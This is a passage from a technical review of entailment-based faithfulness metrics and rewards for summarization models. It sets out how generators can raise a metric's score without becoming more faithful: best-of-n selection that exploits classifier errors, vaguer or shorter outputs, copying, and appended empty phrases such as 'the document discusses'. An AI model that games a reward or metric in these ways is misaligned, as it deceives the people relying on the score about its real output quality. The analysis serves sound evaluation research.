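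Average entailment probability, the best of three entailment metrics, had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall human score. The sample was only 51 summaries, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.53. Unsupported claims were the most common failure, with an average rating of 1.55, and the metric's correlation with those ratings was −0.058, with a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.22. A weak positive correlation is therefore possible, but one strong enough to be useful is unlikely.

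Williams explains this by arguing that a plausible claim that doesn't contradict the record will still get a normal entailment score. That would be true of a test for contradiction, but an unsupported claim is neutral by definition, and an accurate classifier would give it a low probability of entailment. More likely, the classifier could not handle this material. It gave GPT-4o's sentences an average entailment probability of 0.16, so it rejected most of them, supported or not. Averaging over a whole summary then dilutes the effect of any single invented claim.

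In a later test with the same metric, adding related research abstracts to the prompt made summaries score as more faithful, raising the average entailment probability by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). A test on 1,800 pairs can detect a very small change in a score, but the change is little evidence about unsupported claims if the score does not track them.

### How selection finds a classifier's mistakes

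A test measures how often a classifier is wrong on outputs that were selected without it. Training with the classifier changes which outputs the generator produces. In an invented example, 70% of a summarizer's outputs are faithful and score 0.90. Another 28% contain errors that the classifier detects, and they score 0.20. The remaining 2% contain an error that the classifier wrongly treats as very strongly supported, like the house "built for inspection", and they score 0.99.

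This classifier looks excellent in a test, where it scores a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 93% of the time because it detects 28 of every 30 errors. If the summarizer then writes $n$ candidates for each article and the program keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep one with the 0.99 error whenever at least one candidate contains it, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The program keeps a candidate with a detected error only if every candidate contains one, which has probability $0.28^n$.

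| Candidates per article | Average score of the chosen summary | Chosen summaries with an error (%) | Of these errors, missed by the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.71 | 30.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 93 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 27.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 86.7 | 100 |

Choosing among four candidates removes most of the errors, but choosing among 16 brings nearly all of them back, and choosing among 100 makes the summaries far worse than they were without selection. The score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

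Training on a reward applies a similar pressure, and the KL penalty controls how far it goes. With the same numbers, the formula for the ideal end point of Roit and colleagues' method gives errors in about 6% of summaries at $\alpha = 0.1$, down from 30%. Weakening the penalty to $\alpha = 0.01$ raises the exponent on the classifier's score from 9 to 99, and 99.7% of summaries then contain an error. An imperfect classifier can therefore be a good reward as long as training stops early or stays close to the original model.

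Experiments differ in how much training seems to exploit the classifier's errors. Roit and colleagues' summarizer apparently gained little by exploiting them. But in AgreeSum, the classifier could no longer identify better summaries after reward training, as one would expect if the remaining errors were mostly ones it could not detect.

### Ways to a high score that look harmless

A generator can raise its entailment score without exploiting any classifier error by writing vaguer sentences. If a source entails that two astronauts landed in Florida, it also entails that they returned to Earth. More generally, when one sentence entails another, any source that supports the first also supports the second. The vaguer sentence is therefore never less faithful, and even a perfect classifier would not reward the generator for choosing the more specific one. Something else in the training has to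 reward content.

Deleting sentences can similarly raise a summary's score. In the example from Laban and colleagues, the sentence scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 average 0.67, and deleting the third sentence raises the average to 0.985. That deletion improves the summary because the sentence was wrong. But if the third sentence were correct and scored 0.85 because it combined facts from two places in the article, the average would be 0.94, and deleting the sentence would still raise it to 0.985. Roit and colleagues' summaries did become shorter as the weight on the entailment reward increased.

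Copying from the source raises the score because a sentence always entails itself, and it usually prevents real errors. According to *FEQA*, errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. But a generator can combine copied fragments incorrectly, and a classifier that relies on word overlap will miss the error. When Utama and colleagues sorted summaries by how much they copied, a classifier trained on simple artificial errors accepted most of the inconsistent summaries in a group with heavy copying. Its balanced accuracy there was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

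### Separating faithfulness from copying

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure how much of a gain in faithfulness comes from copying. They sorted the Gigaword training headlines into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that also occur in the source. They trained a separate BART model on each group, without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 headlines per model.

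The four models form a curve that shows how faithful ordinary training makes a model at each level of copying. A method improves what the paper calls *effective faithfulness* only if its faithfulness lies above this curve. The last column of the table gives the curve's values, estimated with straight lines between the four models.

| Model | Words found in the source (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Curve at this level of copying (%) |
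|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least extractive quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Trained on all headlines | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Dropping high-loss examples (Kang and Hashimoto) | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Dropping unsupported words (Goyal and Durrett) | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
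| Selecting among the four quarter models | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Both earlier methods beat ordinary training by 3 to 4 points, but neither rose above the curve. Goyal and Durrett's method did rise above it on a second dataset, which consists of how-to articles. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from copying.

Their figures support only a weaker conclusion, that neither method did better on Gigaword than simply training on headlines that are more extractive. Along the curve, the extra copying by Kang and Hashimoto's model accounts for only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points it gained. Most of the gain came from moving closer to the curve, because ordinary training on all the headlines starts well below it. Even the weaker conclusion is uncertain, since each faithfulness figure has a margin of error of at least 2.7 points.

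The last row shows that headlines can be more faithful without more copying. A classifier fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' labels assessed the four models' headlines, and the least extractive one it labeled faithful was selected. The selected headlines were slightly more faithful than those from ordinary training and copied far less. Selecting with the human labels themselves would have made 98% of the headlines faithful, with a similar level of copying.

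Ladhak and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how much copying could contribute to the gains from an entailment reward, although they did not test one. In Roit and colleagues' main experiment, the share of summary words found in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. On the Gigaword curve, a rise of that size corresponds to about 3 points, a small part of the 29-point gain that people measured on XSum. This comparison is only indicative because the two datasets are very different. It would matter much more for AgreeSum, whose reward nearly doubled copying. It also doesn't account for shorter or vaguer summaries, which can score well without copying more.

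### Raising the score by editing the text

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how edits to summaries affect the metrics' scores. They took summaries that people had corrected for an error with as few changes as possible, and had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify the uncorrected versions without changing the facts. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and stay the same after the paraphrase or simplification.

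SummaC-Conv scores did not rise for the corrected summaries, and several metrics changed more for harmless edits than for real corrections. MiniCheck often gave a lower score when a sentence used a negation to state the same fact. The simplest form of the copying route is to add a random sentence from the source to an incorrect summary. This left the error in place but raised most scores, often by as much as fixing the error did.

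They then looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and scored them on their own. Using the fragment "the document discusses" as the whole summary scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a fourth metric, UniEval. Adding such phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" went from 0.005 to 0.49. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries from small models and those from much stronger ones such as GPT-4.

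These edits show that empty phrases can raise the score, but not that training will teach a generator to use them. A policy gradient can only reinforce a phrase that the generator already writes occasionally. But language models often begin summaries with words like "the document discusses", so such phrases would readily come up in training. The result also weakens the common safeguard of testing a model with a different metric from the one used in training. Ye and colleagues did this with SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, and the same empty phrases raise both scores, although their near-identical pairs make this exploit unlikely.

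A prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, was much more robust. It reliably scored the corrected summaries higher, and the added phrases barely changed its scores. However, its prior knowledge could distort its judgments. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, along with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but unsupported by it. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. Using these scores as a reward could train a generator to correct its source instead of reporting it.

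### Two research communities with one problem

Metrics and reward models both read an output and return a score, but Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the researchers who build them work mostly apart. He analyzed the citations of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, using keywords to assign the cited papers to fields. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. As a result, researchers in each field have rediscovered problems such as a preference for long answers or for style over content.

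Some work on reward models has overlooked good existing metrics. On a difficult translation test for reward models, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For faithfulness, Gehrmann used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments about summaries in several languages. A metric trained on such judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. Six prompted language models scored between 0.42 and 0.50, and a general entailment classifier scored lower. Much work on entailment rewards has still relied on general classifiers or prompted models.

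Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods and test data but keep their models separate, because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Yu and colleagues, for example, used the same model to reward faithfulness and to judge the results, so their test could not reveal any of that model's errors that the generator had learned to exploit.

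Switching to another judge for the test may not be enough. On SEAHORSE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict for 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Yet neither model matched the human labels as well as the smaller trained metric. The two models probably rely on similar features of the text, so a generator trained to score well with one could also score well with the other without making fewer errors.

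## Using the same entailment signal without changing the loss

An entailment classifier that can reward a generator can also check the generator's data before training or its outputs afterwards. Both uses leave cross-entropy training unchanged and avoid the instability of reinforcement learning. An entailment loss is therefore worth using only if it prevents errors that these simpler methods don't.

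### Removing headlines that the source does not entail

Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, cleaned the training data. They first had three people judge 1,000 pairs from Gigaword, where the source is the article's first sentence. By majority vote, the source entailed the headline in 70.3% of pairs. With the whole article as the source, the figure rose to 92.8%, so most of the "unsupported" facts in these headlines come from later in the article. Longer sources would fix much of the problem, but training on them would take more compute.

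The team instead fine-tuned an entailment classifier on 761 of the labeled pairs, and it classified 91.7% of another 179 correctly. They then removed every training pair that the classifier rejected. In a third version, they replaced the removed pairs by having a model write new headlines for the same sources.

| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ROUGE-1 | Entailed, by classifier (%) | Truthful, by one judge (%) |
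|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3.8 | 35.80 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Filtered | 2.7 | 35.24 | 91.5 | not judged |
| Filtered, with generated headlines | 3.8 | 35.85 | 93.6 | 85.3 |

The scores in the fourth column come from the same classifier that filtered the data. Those in the last column come from one person who read 109 headlines per model, and the improvement there is nine headlines. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −2 to 19 percentage points. On a Japanese dataset, where the filter removed half of the training pairs, the same comparison gave 101 truthful headlines against 98. No human evaluation measured the effect of filtering alone.

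The new model corrects some errors by leaving details out, as also happens with entailment rewards. For example, the ordinary model placed a killing of five villagers in Kashmir, although the source sentence mentions no place, and the new model's headline omits the location.

Filtering out references that add an unsupported month or city can stop a model from learning to do the same. But training never scores the model's own headlines. The reference in the fencing example is faithful, so the filter would keep it, and nothing would penalize the model for writing "canada". Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sticking to the Facts* that unsupported statements appear even after training on cleaned references, because models also learn false associations. In their example, a model described a man as a criminal defense attorney when his table of facts included the caption "FBI surveillance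 photo". Training on the generated headlines doesn't solve this problem either, because the model learns to imitate their mistakes too.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation removes training examples without using an entailment classifier. It is a useful control because if it worked as well as an entailment filter, the entailment signal would add nothing.

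The model first trains on all the data for 100,000 updates, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad, and the model can learn fluent English even from a bad headline. For the next 100,000 updates, the program tracks the losses of the last 10,000 examples and skips any example whose loss is above a cutoff. By the paper's definition of its setting, the cutoff excluded 60% of examples, far more than the 35% of headlines that needed new facts. The method takes no more training steps than usual.

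Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. However, this gain can't be attributed to truncation alone, because the program also sampled many headlines from the truncated model and kept one from the most probable tenth. The ratings collected by Ladhak and colleagues isolate the effect of truncation. On how-to articles, faithfulness rose only from 86.9% to 87.8%, much less than on Gigaword, and copying also increased.

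A high loss means that a reference surprised the model, and an unsupported statement need not be surprising. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found medical summaries that contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the source lacks. A model soon learns to expect the phrase. On XSum, after one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.049 for references with an unsupported name, date or number and 0.043 for the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily. (Their model had already trained on XSum before the experiment, which may have narrowed the difference.)

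They compared truncation with removing such references directly. The figures are the percentages of generated summaries with at least one unsupported name, date or number.

| Training | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Loss truncation | 72.6 | 58.8 |
| Dropping the whole example | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| Dropping only the unsupported sentence | 70.0 | 32.0 |

Dropping whole examples removed 46% of the XSum training data and 35% of CNN/DailyMail, and left only 245 of 3,568 examples in the medical dataset. Dropping single sentences removed less than 1% of the CNN/DailyMail examples and worked far better there, though perhaps partly because shorter references lead to shorter summaries. Flores and Cohan don't report output lengths and didn't have people judge the summaries. Their program matches names and does not judge entailment, so the table doesn't show how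 an entailment filter would compare with truncation.

### Marking each example and asking for a faithful output

A third method keeps all the data but labels each reference by how noisy it is. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, applied it to WikiBio, where the source is a table of facts about a person and the reference is the first sentence of the person's Wikipedia biography. About 62% of the references contain something that the table lacks. She put one of five tags in front of each table to mark its reference's noise level, then trained the model as usual. At test time, she gave every table the tag for the least noise.

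One version sets the tag by the share of reference words missing from the table. The other compares two models, one that sees the table and one that sees only the sentence so far:

$$\text{noise}(x,y^*) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \neq y^*_t \;\text{ and }\; p_{\text{LM}}(y^*_t) > p_\theta(y^*_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the word that the first model would have chosen, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the second model's probability. Suppose the reference calls someone "a french writer" and the table lists the profession but no nationality. The first model would choose "writer" and gives "french" very little probability, while the second gives some probability to any nationality, so "french" counts as noise.

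Three raters judged the sentences for 200 tables. They found 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, 66% with tags from the two models and 76% with tags from word overlap. Even if the raters had always agreed, the uncertainty interval for the smaller gain of 15 points would run from about 5 to 25 points. The ordinary model's sentences covered an average of 4.5 facts from the table, compared with 4.5 with tags from the two models and 4.3 with tags from word overlap, so the tags from the two models improved faithfulness without reducing coverage. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data lowered BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9, and Filippova did not have people rate that model.

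In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) used an entailment classifier to set a tag. Their chatbot answers from a Wikipedia passage, but the classifier labeled only 23% of the human-written replies as entailed by the passage, so filtering would have discarded about three quarters of the data. On development data, the tag raised the share of the chatbot's replies classified as entailed from 44.4% to 80.0%. A tag for avoiding "I" and "my" raised it to 65.1% without any entailment signal, because many unsupported replies were personal remarks. The same classifier set the entailment tag and measured the results, but human raters also found replies from the full system, which combines several controls, generally more faithful.

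*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) argues that tagging a whole reference is a poor fit, because unsupported content can be traced to single words. Tagging also shares the main limitation of filtering, which is that the model learns what trusted references look like but gets no signal when one of its own sentences is wrong.

### Filtering and marking with the same classifier

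Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, compared the two methods on BBC summaries in 45 languages, using the same classifier and generator design for both. On average across languages, the classifier accepted 41% of the references. They also trained a model on a random subset the same size as the filtered set.

The classifier accepted 64.4% of summaries after training on all references, 72.2% after filtering and 69.6% after training on the random subset. Removing references at random therefore produced two thirds of the gain from filtering. Random removal leaves the remaining references just as unfaithful, so the most likely explanation is that a model gradually learns to add facts, and learns this less when it trains on less data. The ordinary model's entailment score peaked after 3,600 training steps, while its ROUGE score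 peaked after 15,000. However, each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

People then judged summaries of 100 articles per language, with three raters for each. For each method, Aharoni and colleagues tested the saved version with the best ROUGE score and the one with the best entailment score.

| Training | Version chosen by | Attributable (%) | Good summary (%) | Length relative to reference |
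|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references | ROUGE | 44 | 37 | 0.93 |
| All references | Entailment | 47 | 40 | 0.88 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 46 | 39 | 0.89 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 52 | 45 | 0.87 |
| Marked | ROUGE | 49 | 41 | 1.00 |
| Marked | Entailment | 47 | 40 | 0.81 |

The best filtered model beats the usual baseline by 8 points, but 3 of those come from stopping earlier, which requires no filter. The other 5 are the fairest estimate of what filtering adds, since the models in the second and fourth rows use the same stopping rule and write summaries of almost the same length. Raters did not see summaries from the model trained on the random subset, so some of these 5 points may come from training on less data.

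### Choosing among outputs and steering the next word

Selection chooses among a generator's outputs without changing the generator. Falke and colleagues used it to rerank finished summaries. Rashkin and colleagues had their chatbot write up to ten replies, stopping at the first that passed the entailment classifier and two simpler tests. The share of entailed replies rose from 45.1% to 74.7% on test conversations about familiar topics. For the remaining quarter, none of the ten replies passed all three tests. Selection can't help when every candidate is wrong, which is most likely when the model makes the same error consistently.

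Steering applies the classifier before a mistake is complete. An earlier method, which *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) calls lookahead, completes the summary from each candidate word and scores the result. This is slow, and an error in the generated ending lowers the score of a correct beginning.

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with about one billion parameters to judge unfinished text directly. A beginning counts as entailed if some sensible continuation would make a text that the source entails. In the fencing example, "china" counts as entailed because the headline could continue "china loses to france", but "china beats" does not. To get training labels, they located the first unsupported passage in a summary, then labeled every beginning that stops before it as entailed and every beginning that includes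 it as not entailed.

At each step, the classifier scores the current text with each likely next word added. If the probability of entailment $p_i$ is below 0.5, the program lowers that word's logit:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \lambda \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \lambda = 5$$

Suppose the generator gives "canada" a probability of 0.50, "france" 0.35 and "china" 0.15, and the classifier gives "canada" 0.20 and the other two more than 0.5. The penalty divides the probability of "canada" by 4⁵, or 1,024. After rescaling, "france" has a probability of 0.70, "china" 0.30 and "canada" 0.001.

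The only candidates are the most probable words, whose probabilities together reach 0.9. If the generator had given "canada" a probability of 0.95 as the first word, that word would have been the only candidate, and the penalty would have changed nothing.

The next table shows the average share of summary sentences that a large version of MiniCheck accepted and the time per summary on one GPU.

| Llama generator | XSum, plain (%) | XSum, steered (%) | CNN/DailyMail, plain (%) | CNN/DailyMail, steered (%) | XSum, seconds, plain | XSum, seconds, steered |
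|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Lookahead took 114 seconds per XSum summary with the smallest generator and reached only 70.9%. When an ordinary entailment classifier replaced the new one in steering the largest generator on XSum, the score fell to 79.7%, lower than without steering. Harary and colleagues say that the steered 3-billion-parameter model matches the unsteered 8-billion-parameter one with half the memory, but that holds on XSum and not on CNN/DailyMail.

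No people rated these summaries, and one of the paper's own examples of success suggests that human ratings were needed. The article reports that a footballer, Pidgeley, had been playing for Leatherhead and could soon make his "Rovers debut", apparently for Forest Green Rovers. The plain summary says that he plays for Forest Green. Harary and colleagues count this as invented, though most readers would infer that he had joined the club. The steered summary calls him a "Leatherhead player" and gives him "over 260 league appearances", but the article has 260 appearances and doesn't say that all were in the league.

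### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Comparisons between an entailment loss and these methods should use the same classifier and the same starting model. Roit and colleagues did so when they compared their reward with training on filtered and marked references. But their most faithful summaries were also the shortest, and they did not test selection or steering.

To control for length, researchers could tune each method until the average lengths match, or plot faithfulness against length for several settings of each method. They also need to control for copying in the same way, and can use Ladhak and colleagues' curve as an example. Given Aharoni and colleagues' results, they also need to use the same rule for when to stop training every method, and to compare every filtered subset with a random one.

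Compute is harder to equalize, because training happens once, while steering adds computation to every output. One of Roit and colleagues' large training runs used about 3.9 million chip-seconds (17 hours on 64 chips). Steering the 8-billion-parameter model adds 1.9 seconds per XSum summary, so it would use as much time after about two million summaries. This is only a rough guide because the chips and models differ, but steering would probably use less compute than training for a newspaper that summarizes a few hundred articles a day, and more for a search engine. A fair test could give selection the same compute as reward training and let it choose among as many candidates as that allows, though the classifier's mistakes limit how many are useful.

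People would then have to judge the outputs, and judge more of them than usual. If about half of the summaries are faithful, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two methods with 80% probability takes nearly 1,600 independently judged summaries per method. Most human evaluations of entailment losses have used 100.
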